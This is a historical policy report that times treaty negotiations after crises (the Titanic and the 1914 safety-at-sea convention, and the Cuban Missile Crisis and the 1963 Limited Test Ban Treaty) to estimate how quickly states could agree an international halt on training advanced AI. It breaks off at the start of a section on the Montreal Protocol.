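# How Quickly States Have Negotiated Treaties After a Crisis, and What This Implies for an AI Halt

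## What is timed when a treaty follows a crisis

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Many treaties result from years of diplomacy without an emergency, but some follow a shock such as a shipwreck, a reactor accident, a war scare or an epidemic. Historians and diplomats often call these treaties fast or slow. Readers can check that claim only if they know which two dates are meant, because a treaty passes through several stages, and a single stage can take a few days or several years.

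The speed of treaty-making after a crisis matters for artificial intelligence because some policy researchers expect binding rules, if they come, to follow a disaster. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rivalry between the United States and China, among other obstacles, makes enforceable coordination close to impossible at present, but that an AI crisis could create a narrow opening for it. They urge governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks beforehand. If governments don't, and the leading states decide after a crisis that they want to stop training the most advanced systems, they will have to negotiate a treaty without a draft. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that such openings close as attention shifts and interests become entrenched again, so a negotiation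 that runs too long may end with no agreement.

In this report, an AI halt is an international agreement to stop training AI systems above an agreed level of capability or computing power, either for a set time or until the parties have met stated conditions. A company's pause on its own training does not count, nor does a national law, because neither commits any other state. A halt applies only to training stronger systems, so existing ones stay in use.

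### The stages of a treaty

The shock is the event or finding from which timing starts, such as an overnight disaster at sea or the publication of a scientific paper. Governments can lose time even at this stage, because they first have to establish what happened and whether it calls for a common response. This could be difficult with AI because, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. States might well dispute both the date of the shock and its cause.

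The next step is the mandate, the formal decision by states to negotiate an agreement on a stated subject. An international organisation or a group of governments may make this decision. When states argue over a mandate, they usually disagree about its scope, and a state whose participation the others need can delay the process by staying away.

Delegates then draft the treaty, turning their positions into articles. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) describes this process, drawing on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts and on ten arms control treaties. Most of the bargaining happens in small groups, whose members the chair often picks, and an incompetent or partisan chair can make progress impossible in most circumstances. Delegates also work under instructions from their governments, so one government that is slow to decide can delay everyone.

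Adoption is the moment when the negotiating states settle the final wording, but it does not yet bind any of them. One determined state can block adoption if the conference works by consensus, while states that lose a vote can still stay out of the treaty. Signature is a state's formal endorsement of the text. It is usually subject to ratification, the state's formal consent to be bound, which usually requires approval at home first. At that stage the power to delay passes from diplomats to parliaments and to ministers, who may by then have other priorities.

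Entry into force is the date from which a treaty binds the states that have ratified it. The text normally sets the condition, which may be a calendar date, a number of ratifications, or ratification by particular states. UNIDO's *Vienna Convention on law of treaties* (2010) defines a "contracting State" as one that has consented to be bound, whether or not the treaty is in force, and a "party" as one that has consented and for which the treaty is in force. The wait for entry into force can last years, even for a new version of an existing treaty. States adopted the present Safety of Life at Sea Convention, the fifth version, on 1 November 1974, and it entered into force more than five and a half years later, on 25 May 1980, according to *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, published by IMO, the UN shipping agency.

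The last stage is working verification, meaning the inspections, monitoring and reporting that parties use to check each other's compliance. A treaty can be in force for some time before verification works, because inspectors have to be hired, equipment installed and access to sites arranged. For an AI halt, this stage could matter more than entry into force, because a government that suspects a rival of training AI in secret has a reason to keep training too.

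States can shorten the wait through provisional application, in which they agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. This does not help much where a constitution requires parliament's approval first.

Prior text saves time at an earlier stage. It means draft articles, guidelines or an existing treaty, written before the shock, that negotiators can work from. Bennett found that in most cases people had done a great deal of work on definitions or verification methods years, sometimes decades, before official negotiations began. A short conference may therefore be only the last stage of a long process. The Moscow talks that produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 took twelve days, for example, but that figure leaves out any earlier work the delegates drew on.

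Negotiating time runs from the mandate, or from the first session if there was no formal mandate, to an agreed text. Diplomats have the most control over this period, but much of the process comes before or after it.

### The Titanic and the convention of 1914

The first Safety of Life at Sea Convention followed the sinking of the *Titanic*, which struck an iceberg late on 14 April 1912 and sank early the next morning, with the loss of more than 1,500 lives. Public pressure led to official action at once. *The International Ice Patrol* (Khan 2017), a legal history of the episode, records that a US Senate subcommittee held its first hearing on 19 April and that the American and British inquiries had both reported by the end of July. On 28 June, according to the US government's Monthly Catalog, a joint resolution of Congress proposed an international maritime conference. This resolution is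 the closest thing to a mandate in the case, but it came from only one country's legislature, and the delegates did not meet until more than sixteen months later.

Delegates met in London on 12 November 1913. Committees worked in parallel on ship construction, lifesaving appliances, radiotelegraphy, navigation and certificates. Thirteen states signed the convention on 20 January 1914, and Australia, Canada and New Zealand signed alongside Britain. The Spectator (1914) marvelled that almost unanimous agreement had come "in two months on one of the most technical and complex subjects imaginable".

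Sources disagree on the opening date. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* gives 23 November. The minutes of the opening session, which Khan cites, are dated 12 November, and Marine Review (1915), an American trade journal published a year after the event, gives the same date. The two dates are only eleven days apart. The intervals below use 12 November, the safer date, and take 15 April 1912 as the date of the shock.

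| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock to proposal for a conference | 15 April 1912 | 28 June 1912 | 74 days |
| Shock to first session | 15 April 1912 | 12 November 1913 | 576 days (19 months) |
| First session to signed text | 12 November 1913 | 20 January 1914 | 69 days (10 weeks) |
| Shock to signed text | 15 April 1912 | 20 January 1914 | 645 days (21 months) |
| Signature to first ratification | 20 January 1914 | 30 December 1914 | 344 days (11 months) |
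| Signature to planned entry into force | 20 January 1914 | 1 July 1915 | 527 days (17 months) |
| Shock to planned entry into force | 15 April 1912 | 1 July 1915 | 1,172 days (3 years 2 months) |

The treaty took ten weeks to negotiate, counting from the first session. If the resolution of June 1912 is treated as a mandate and the count starts there, it took nearly nineteen months.

The ten weeks are impressive because the delegates had little existing text to work from. An international conference in Washington had discussed maritime safety in 1889, and since 1898 the main Atlantic steamship companies had kept to agreed lanes under a private arrangement. Otherwise there were mostly separate national laws, and Khan judges that many, if not most, of the convention's rules were new. The delegates changed little on the difficult question of Atlantic shipping lanes. Britain had proposed three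 options, two of which would have had governments make ships follow the lanes. The conference chose the mildest, which let the companies choose their routes and required them only to publish their choice. Khan attributes this to the freedom of the seas and the shipmaster's traditional right to choose his course, so haste was probably not the main reason. Still, the conference might not have finished in January if it had insisted on compulsory lanes.

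The First World War interrupted ratification of the 1914 convention on safety of life at sea. States had until 31 December 1914 to ratify, and the convention was to take effect on 1 July 1915. By the deadline only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden had ratified, and Britain, depositing its ratification on 30 December, reserved the right to put off enforcing some provisions until the fighting ended. In the United States, the President sent the convention to the Senate on 17 March 1914, according to a contemporary note titled *International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea*. The Senate consented, with a reservation, nine months later, on 16 December, according to the Monthly Catalog's *Safety of life* entry, but the United States still did not ratify. Phillips and Sirkar (2012), in *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914*, say that the United States and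 many other countries suspended their efforts because of the war.

Britain had a statute ready, which Parliament passed on 10 August 1914, days after Britain entered the war. It was due to start on the same date, 1 July 1915, but in June 1915 a minister told the Commons that the government had postponed it to January 1916 (Hansard, 1915). The Act allowed postponements of up to a year at a time, and governments kept using them. An order of November 1928 moved the start to 1930 (The London Gazette, 1928).

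The 1914 convention seems to have been formally in force among five states but hardly applied in practice. Two official databases, UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* and the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the safety of life at sea*, list it as in force from 1 July 1915. The British entry needs some care, because it also dates Romania's ratification to 1905, nine years before the text existed. Khan writes that the convention never entered into force, but he acknowledges in a note that its wording should have bound the five states that ratified it, though nobody seems to have treated it as binding. Those five would have covered only 39 per cent of the cost of the ice patrol that the convention set up. The Spectator (1929) complained that none of the ratifying states had enforced all the regulations.

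One part of the convention, the ice patrol, did start early. The convention provided for ships to patrol the North Atlantic and warn of icebergs, with the United States in charge and the interested powers sharing the cost. Bassett recounts in *International Ice Observation and Ice Patrol Service* that Britain, on behalf of those powers, asked the United States on 31 January 1914 whether it would begin at once on the agreed terms. The President gave the order on 7 February, eighteen days after signature and almost seventeen months ahead of schedule. This was provisional application in substance, even if the governments did not call it that. Starting early was easy in this case because the US Navy had already patrolled the ice on its own initiative in 1912, and the shipping companies had welcomed the idea because it cost them nothing. An AI halt would ask the leading developers to give up something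 they value a great deal, so early application would be harder to get.

States replaced the convention in 1929. The second London conference opened on 16 April, and delegates signed the new text on 31 May, according to a trade report from that summer, Maritime History of the Great Lakes' *International Conference of 1929 Agrees on All Measures to Increase Safety*. This took 45 days, compared with 69 in 1913–14, even though there were more signatories (eighteen, according to Hoover (1929), *Message to the Senate Transmitting a Convention for the Promotion of Safety*) and no new disaster on the scale of the *Titanic* to hurry them. The 1929 delegates were revising an existing treaty, which fits the idea that prior text saves time, although two conferences are too few to establish it.

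Depending on what is timed, the treaty after the *Titanic* took ten weeks, 21 months, more than three years on the original plan, or over seventeen years if one waits for the text that replaced it. Two of these measures seem most useful for an AI halt. A government can use the negotiating time, ten weeks here, to estimate how long its diplomats will need once talks begin. The time from the shock to an agreed text, 21 months here, also includes the months before talks began, which made up nearly nine-tenths of the total. Neither measure gives the date on which training would stop. That date depends on ratification or provisional application, and on whether the parties can check each other, so the later intervals need separate figures.

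### Which cases to time

A past case is useful for the AI question if the crisis and the agreed text both have firm dates, and if we can find out how much of the text existed before the crisis. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty meets these conditions. It also resembles a halt in substance, because hostile powers gave up part of a dangerous activity in which they led. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted products that private companies made and sold. The fast end of the range includes the agreements that states reached within weeks or months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the attacks of September 2001 and the use of chemical weapons in Syria in 2013. The WHO Pandemic Agreement is at the slow end, since states had not finished it six years after COVID-19 appeared.

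These cases are a selected sample, because in nearly all of them states did agree on something. The 1854 collision that sank the steamer *Arctic*, killing more than 300 people, led a US naval officer to propose Atlantic shipping lanes but led to no treaty, so it has no negotiating time to put in a table. If enough crises like that one are left out, the average makes a quick treaty look more likely than it was. Bennett's ten treaties have the same limitation, because he chose them partly for their ratifications and rates of compliance. His finding that most successful treaties followed long preparation is believable, but it cannot show that failed ones had less. Wilkinson and colleagues took more care to include a bad outcome, comparing the disjointed response to COVID-19 with the 2007–08 financial crisis and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, but three crises are too few to estimate a success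 rate. The durations of finished treaties show how long agreement took when states reached it, but not how likely they were to reach it.

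## The Limited Test Ban Treaty after the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1958 to 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on its text in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the two superpowers close to war. By the time they agreed, the three governments had been discussing a test ban, with interruptions, for almost five years, and the Americans and British had proposed a draft of the limited treaty two months before the crisis ended. The case is therefore a much better guide to how fast states can finish a treaty than to how fast they can write one from nothing.

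### Four years of talks before the crisis

Public demand for a test ban dates from 1954, when an American thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific contaminated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing a month later, but testing continued. By 1958, the United States had carried out 197 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 103 and Britain 21, according to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of test-ban diplomacy from the UN's disarmament research institute.

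Governments needed to know whether they could detect secret tests before they agreed to a ban. At President Eisenhower's suggestion, scientists from East and West met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They proposed a network of stations that would use seismic, acoustic and radio instruments and collect radioactive debris. Inspectors would visit the site of any event that the stations could not identify. The scientists concluded that this system could identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT).

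On 31 October 1958, the three nuclear powers opened talks in Geneva on a total test ban and suspended their own tests while they talked. The moratorium rested on separate declarations rather than a binding treaty, and there were no inspections.

The scientists' agreement soon broke down. A group of American weapons scientists led by Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, published studies of how a state could muffle an underground explosion. Tests in the open spread debris that other countries can collect, but an underground test may produce only a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake. American negotiators therefore insisted on a right to send inspectors, and Soviet negotiators treated inspection as a cover for spying. In 1960 the Eisenhower administration proposed a partial ban, limited to tests that other states could detect from a distance. The idea behind the 1963 treaty was thus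 about two years old when the missile crisis began.

The Geneva delegates still produced a good deal of text for a total ban. Australia's prime minister, Menzies, recounted the following year in *Statement by the Prime Minister* that they had adopted a preamble, seventeen articles and two annexes by the time they adjourned in December 1960. The United Nations' *Letter dated 3 June 1961* (1961) records that the United States and Britain presented a complete draft on 18 April 1961, at the conference's 292nd meeting. Control remained in dispute. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the US State Department's digest of its arms control papers for 1961 to 1963, the Soviet Union wanted a three-man body to run the detection system instead of a single administrator, and held that three inspections a year would be enough.

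The moratorium had lasted almost three years when it ended within days. Moscow announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again, and on 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, President Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume. Johnson says the United States resumed first, but that looks like a slip, since the Soviet delegate himself later told the Geneva negotiators that none of the three powers had tested before September 1961. The moratorium was not legally binding and required no notice to end, and an AI halt that rested only on parallel promises by governments could end just as abruptly. By Johnson's count, the Soviet Union carried out an estimated 93 tests in the atmosphere and the United States 39 from September 1961 to the end of 1962.

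### The two drafts of August 1962

In March 1962 the talks moved to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a new body in Geneva with five members from NATO, five from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned countries. That summer Secretary of State Dean Rusk saw no use in haggling over the number of inspections with the Soviet government, which said it would accept none. The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, received new instructions to keep offering a comprehensive treaty, and to propose a limited one if the Soviets would not agree to international control. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain submitted a draft of each.

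Dean explained both drafts the next day, as recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962). The comprehensive draft banned all tests everywhere and set up an organisation to verify compliance, run by a fifteen-member commission. The Western side would have four members, the Soviet bloc would have four, and the three nuclear powers would jointly nominate the other seven. The parties would build and staff some of the monitoring stations under the commission's supervision. When the stations recorded an unexplained tremor, the commission's executive officer would certify it as eligible for inspection, and the other side could then demand a visit. The host country would have to give the inspectors immediate access, up to a fixed number of visits a year.

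The limited draft had none of this machinery. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where states could detect an explosion with their own instruments. It allowed underground tests unless their debris crossed a border. Dean said such a treaty "would not take long to negotiate".

The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected both drafts the same afternoon. The comprehensive draft kept the inspections that his government had already refused. He objected that the limited draft, by banning three kinds of testing, would legalize the fourth, underground testing. He quoted Dean's remark that small underground tests could bring large military gains, and said the Soviet Union would not sign any agreement that allowed underground explosions.

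Eleven months later it signed one. If the Cuban crisis caused the treaty, this reversal is what it has to explain.

### From the crisis to the Moscow talks

The crisis ended on 28 October 1962, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In their closing messages, Khrushchev said he wanted to continue the exchange of views on banning nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that "perhaps now, as we step back from danger", they could make real progress on arms control.

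After the crisis, the American and Soviet governments went back to arguing about inspections. In September 1962, scientists from both countries had endorsed automatic seismic stations, which diplomats called "black boxes", at one of the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial meetings between scientists of the two blocs. Khrushchev saw the boxes as a way to monitor a ban. Kennedy's advisers thought a reliable system would need many more than the two or three Khrushchev had mentioned, as well as some inspections.

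On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that he would accept the American offer of two to four inspections a year. Kennedy knew of no such offer. The figure came from two informal conversations between Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, held without an interpreter. Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes, and an aide who was present confirmed his figures. Soviet negotiators kept referring to the two-to-four offer. In March 1963 William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, told the Geneva committee that he regretted any misunderstanding, but that two to four inspections were not enough.

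The two sides were probably further apart than they looked on paper. Their positions differed by only four to eight inspections a year, and the British delegate had said as early as August that only "a double handful at most" stood in the way of a complete ban. But by July Khrushchev would not admit a single inspector.

The committee met from 26 November to 20 December 1962 and again from 12 February to 10 April 1963, holding 25 plenary meetings in the second period, according to the United Nations (1963). More than five months after the crisis, the regular negotiators had still not reached an agreement on testing.

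The crisis led more directly to a smaller agreement. On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up a hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, so that their leaders would not have to rely on slow diplomatic channels in another emergency. The memorandum took effect on signature, 235 days after the crisis ended. Although it did not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors, it came only a month before the text of the test ban.

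The three leaders had meanwhile taken over the test ban negotiations from the committee. Johnson dates the suggestion of separate three-power talks to April 1963. Early in June, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev about them, and on 10 June Kennedy announced in a speech at American University in Washington that the three governments would send senior negotiators to Moscow in July. He also said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did the same, as Meisler reported at the time in *A Ban Talks in Moscow Moratorium on Tests*. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech, Khrushchev later called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. The announcement is the closest thing to a mandate for the Moscow talks, and it came more than seven months after the crisis.

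Khrushchev answered on 2 July in East Berlin. He was now ready for a ban in the three environments, which needed no inspection and so removed the dispute that had blocked the talks since 1958. But he coupled the ban with a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. This created a new dispute, because the Americans and British could not promise such a pact without consulting their allies.

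### What the negotiators did in Moscow

Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, who had dealt with Stalin during the Second World War. His instructions of 10 July were to seek the most comprehensive ban he could get and, since the President did not expect that to succeed, to settle for a ban in the three environments. Lord Hailsham, the science minister, led the British team. They arrived in Moscow on 14 July, according to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963), and the three delegations initialled the treaty on the 25th. The usual figure of twelve days counts both of those dates, while the time from the first meeting, on 15 July, was ten days.

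Khrushchev ended the discussion of inspection at the first meeting. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev would not accept even the two or three visits he had agreed to before. Khrushchev said Western assurances that inspectors would not spy reminded him of a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. He then handed over short Soviet drafts of a three-environment treaty and the non-aggression pact. Harriman gave him copies of the limited draft of August 1962.

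The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, went through the Anglo-American draft the next day. His comments, which Harriman recorded in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, are the best evidence of how much the existing draft helped. Gromyko accepted the clause on underground explosions whose debris crossed a border and the promise not to help other states to test. He also accepted that the treaty would enter into force after ratification and that amendments would need the consent of all three original parties. He objected to the provisions on peaceful explosions and withdrawal. One day into the talks, the two sides disagreed only about those provisions and some matters of wording in the text.

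The clause on peaceful explosions would have let a state use a nuclear device for engineering projects, such as digging a canal, if all three original parties agreed. Gromyko said the clause would add a second exception to a treaty that already exempted underground tests. Harriman replied that Americans had high hopes for such projects and that two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve whatever he signed.

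The withdrawal clause mattered more to Washington because of China, which did not yet have a bomb but was likely to test one. Harriman told Gromyko that his government would see the clause differently if Moscow could assure it that China would join, but Gromyko could not. Gromyko had a similar worry about France, which already had a bomb and might go on testing outside the treaty, but he preferred to state it separately because an exit clause would make a poor impression on the public. Hailsham sympathised, saying it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage.

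The Americans planned to give up the clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions in return for a right to withdraw from the treaty, as Harriman and Fisher explained in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* shows that by the third day of talks Harriman was telling Gromyko that the withdrawal clause was the more important of the two. On 18 July Gromyko produced a Soviet withdrawal clause, on the understanding that the clause on peaceful explosions would be dropped.

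The State Department's summary dates this bargain to 17 July, but that agreement covered only the principle, and the wording took until the 22nd. Washington objected that the first Soviet version would let any party leave on 90 days' notice for any reason, which the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State* calls "totally illusory". Harriman tried a text that tied withdrawal to a nuclear explosion and set a time limit so that no state could cite an event in the distant past (Office of the Historian, *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*). He finally accepted a Soviet proposal with two changes to its English translation. "Contents" became "subject matter" and "extraordinary circumstances" became "extraordinary events", but the Russian text did not change (Office of the Historian, *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*).

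Two political questions remained. The Soviet draft had included France among the parties, although no French delegate was present and France had no intention of joining. Khrushchev agreed on the first day to leave France out, but reserved the right to reconsider if French tests continued. The non-aggression pact took longer to settle. Gromyko raised it at meeting after meeting, and the Americans and British offered only to discuss it with their allies. He eventually agreed that the test ban did not depend on the pact. The delegations then spent about two more days on the wording of a communiqué before initialling the treaty.

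### How the signed text differed from the draft

The 1963 treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), has five articles, one fewer than the August draft.

| Subject | Limited draft, 27 August 1962 | Signed text, 5 August 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Banned | Banned |
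| Underground tests | Allowed unless debris crosses a border | Allowed unless debris crosses a border |
| Peaceful explosions in the three environments | Allowed if all three original parties consent, or under a procedure still to be written | Banned |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A breach by another party, a dangerous test by an outsider, or a dangerous test of unknown origin | "Extraordinary events" that in the state's own judgement jeopardise its supreme interests |
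| Steps before withdrawal | A conference of the parties, then formal notice | Three months' notice |
| Amendment | Two-thirds of the parties, including all three original ones | A majority of the parties, including all three original ones |
| International inspection | None | None |

Dropping the clause on peaceful explosions made the ban wider. Article I covers weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion" (National Archives, *Test Ban Treaty*, the American copy of the text), so a state cannot carry out a test in the air and claim it was for engineering. But Harriman and Gromyko agreed on record that a party could later propose an amendment to permit peaceful uses, and Harriman asked that amendments need only a simple majority, partly to make that easier.

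The Americans got a withdrawal clause, but it was looser than the one they had drafted. Their August draft would have required a withdrawing state to explain its reasons to a conference. Under the signed treaty, a state only has to give notice, and it alone decides whether events are extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal.

The negotiators also settled the rules for joining in Moscow. The treaty is open to every state, so France and China could have joined later without new negotiations. Gromyko had offered Moscow as the sole depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives ratifications. Harriman preferred a neutral country, and they compromised by giving the job to all three original parties. A government could therefore join through whichever of the three recognised it, which mattered for East Germany.

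Kuznetsov had complained that a limited ban would legalise underground tests. The treaty addressed this in two passages, neither of which set a date for ending all tests. At Gromyko's insistence, the delegates added a sentence to Article I saying that the clause on debris did not prejudice a future treaty against all tests. The preamble also commits the parties to seek an end to all test explosions "for all time".

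The August draft of the limited treaty had already left out inspection, so the negotiators in Moscow did not remove it. They gave up the comprehensive draft, with its commission, stations and yearly quota of visits, in one afternoon.

### Ratification, and the intervals

The three foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. Kennedy's officials had begun seeking the Senate's support while Harriman was still negotiating. The State Department held a special meeting on 21 July about possible trouble in Congress, and reported that most of the key senators supported the treaty. Kennedy included several senators in the delegation to the signing. Rusk consulted three Senate committees, and because they were looking closely for ambiguity, he had Harriman clarify with Gromyko that the treaty would not limit the use of nuclear weapons in self-defence (Office of the Historian, *Telegram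 From the Department of State*). Rusk and Harriman also reassured the military chiefs that underground testing could continue.

The Senate gave its consent on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. The Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1964) records that the three governments deposited their ratifications on 10 October and that the treaty entered into force that day. Other states had been signing since 8 August, but they could not delay the treaty because it needed only those three ratifications.

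The table below dates the shock to 28 October 1962 and the agreed text to 25 July 1963, when it was initialled.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Geneva session to agreed text | 31 October 1958 | 25 July 1963 | 1,728 days (4 years 9 months) |
| Limited draft to agreed text | 27 August 1962 | 25 July 1963 | 332 days (11 months) |
| Shock to announcement of the Moscow talks | 28 October 1962 | 10 June 1963 | 225 days (7 months) |
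| Announcement to agreed text | 10 June 1963 | 25 July 1963 | 45 days (6 weeks) |
| Moscow opening to agreed text | 15 July 1963 | 25 July 1963 | 10 days |
| Shock to agreed text | 28 October 1962 | 25 July 1963 | 270 days (9 months) |
| Signature to entry into force | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 66 days (9 weeks) |
| Moscow opening to entry into force | 15 July 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 87 days (12 weeks) |
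| Shock to entry into force | 28 October 1962 | 10 October 1963 | 347 days (11 months) |

The test ban treaty's text was agreed 270 days after the crisis, compared with 645 days for the convention that followed the sinking of the *Titanic*. In both cases, nearly all of that time passed before the decisive conference opened (260 of the 270 days for the test ban). The biggest difference was in ratification, which took nine weeks in 1963 but was interrupted by war in 1914.

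A government without a draft treaty could not count on reaching agreement in ten days, or even nine months. It would be closer to the position of the delegates who began talks in Geneva in 1958. Their four years and nine months are not a fair estimate either, because they spent much of that time on a total ban that the three powers never agreed to. The National Archives' *Milestone Documents* puts the whole effort at eight years and attributes its length to the technical problems of verification and to swings in East-West relations.

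### How far the crisis caused the treaty

The best argument that the crisis helped bring about the treaty is the Soviet reversal. Moscow refused a three-environment ban in August 1962 but proposed one itself in July 1963, after the two leaders had come close to nuclear war. Johnson thinks that the talks might otherwise have gone on for years with little progress, and that the shared danger made governments return to negotiations. The leaders' closing letters of October 1962 are consistent with this account.

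The Geneva talks did not advance that winter, even though the memory of the crisis was fresh, which suggests that fear of war was not enough to produce a treaty. The delegations argued instead about what Dean had said to a Soviet official without an interpreter. Any effect the crisis had seems to have come through Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan personally, and they did not act on it until June.

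Fallout was a much older concern. During the 1950s doctors and dentists had found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's teeth, and by 1963 American senators were receiving large numbers of letters, phone calls and petitions. In late 1962, 37 non-nuclear states at the UN demanded an end to atmospheric testing by 1 January 1963. Kennedy seems to have taken the health risk more seriously than his advisers did. According to a memorandum of a meeting in April 1962, "everyone but the President" thought radiation in milk "no real problem". Concern about fallout explains well why the three governments chose these environments, since the public most wanted a ban on open-air tests. It does not explain the date, because the pressure was already strong when Kuznetsov said no in August 1962.

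Alternatively, the superpowers may have agreed to a ban because both had finished testing for the time being. When Kuznetsov refused the limited draft, the Soviet Union was in the middle of a test series, and the press had already reported eight explosions. The United States was running its own series in the Pacific, which ended on 3 November 1962. The following July, Khrushchev told Harriman that there had been enough tests and that it was hardly necessary to continue. Both sides therefore gave up less by accepting a ban in 1963 than they would have a year earlier. This explains the timing about as well as the crisis does, and the two explanations are hard to separate because the American series and the crisis ended within a week of each other.

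China gave each side a further reason to want a ban. Harriman told reporters after his return that it was "fairly plain" that Khrushchev wanted to show the Chinese Communists that coexistence with the West could bring results, according to Real Time 1960s' *Harriman nuclear test ban received in Moscow with real rejoicing*, a repost of a press report from that week. This is an American's reading of a Soviet motive and should be treated with some caution. Harriman had spoken with Khrushchev several times that month but had negotiated mostly with Gromyko. The Americans hoped that a ban would make it harder for new countries to build a bomb. When Harriman brought up China on the first day, Khrushchev looked around the table and asked where China was.

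The earlier drafts help explain why the negotiations moved quickly once the Soviets were willing to agree, since Gromyko could accept most of the articles as written and spend his time on the two he disliked. The limited draft had gone unused for almost eleven months, however, so the drafts cannot explain why the Soviets became willing.

Most likely, the crisis made the leaders more willing to make a deal, the end of the test series and the quarrel with China made a treaty less of a sacrifice or more useful, and earlier drafts let them finish negotiating it in ten days. A single case cannot show how much the crisis contributed. Without the other conditions, an equally serious crisis might not produce a treaty in nine months.

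### The price of leaving out underground tests

The three powers stopped exploding weapons in the open air, which was a large gain for public health, but they kept testing underground. In August 1963, the month of the signing, the US Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of higher-yield underground tests. More than a hundred other states joined the treaty, but China and France did not. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, and France was still testing in the atmosphere over the Pacific in 1974.

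Johnson argues that the limited ban made a total ban harder to get. Campaigners had built their case on fallout, and once the explosions moved underground, the public no longer faced that danger or had a visible reminder of the arms race. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground weapon tests below 150 kilotons, but the head of a later British delegation thought this ceiling was too high to seriously limit weapons development. Three-power talks on a complete ban ran from 1977 to 1980 and failed.

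The negotiators of 1963 probably could not have secured a comprehensive treaty. Khrushchev refused every inspection, and Kennedy's scientists told him that without inspections nobody could tell some underground tests from earthquakes. The American military chiefs had no major objection to the limited treaty, partly because it let them keep testing underground. A complete ban would have needed approval from Moscow and then the Senate without that concession. The main drawback of the limited treaty was that it removed much of the pressure to negotiate a complete ban later.

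States began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 25 January 1994. India blocked the consensus that the conference required, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where no single country could veto it, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996. The negotiations took two years and seven months. In an interview for ADST, an association that collects diplomats' recollections, the chief American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called that rapid for a treaty of its size. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, 33 years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed in Moscow. It bans all nuclear explosions in every environment and includes a worldwide monitoring system and on-site inspections, both of which the August 1962 drafters had wanted.

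The comprehensive treaty has still not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear programmes or capabilities, and at the end of 2008 nine of them had not ratified it, including the United States, whose Senate had voted against ratification in 1999. Indonesia ratified in 2012, leaving eight. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its 2000 ratification, which brought the number back to nine.

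## The Montreal Protocol and the ozone hole, 1974 to 1989

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. States adopted it on 16 September 1987, 28 months after British scientists reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica that soon became known as the ozone hole. Governments had been negotiating about these chemicals since 1982, although popular accounts often start with the discovery. Eight weeks before the scientists published, governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer and agreed to aim for a protocol by 1987. Because they set that goal before the discovery was published, it is hard to say what the discovery contributed to the protocol.

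### Eleven years of argument before the discovery

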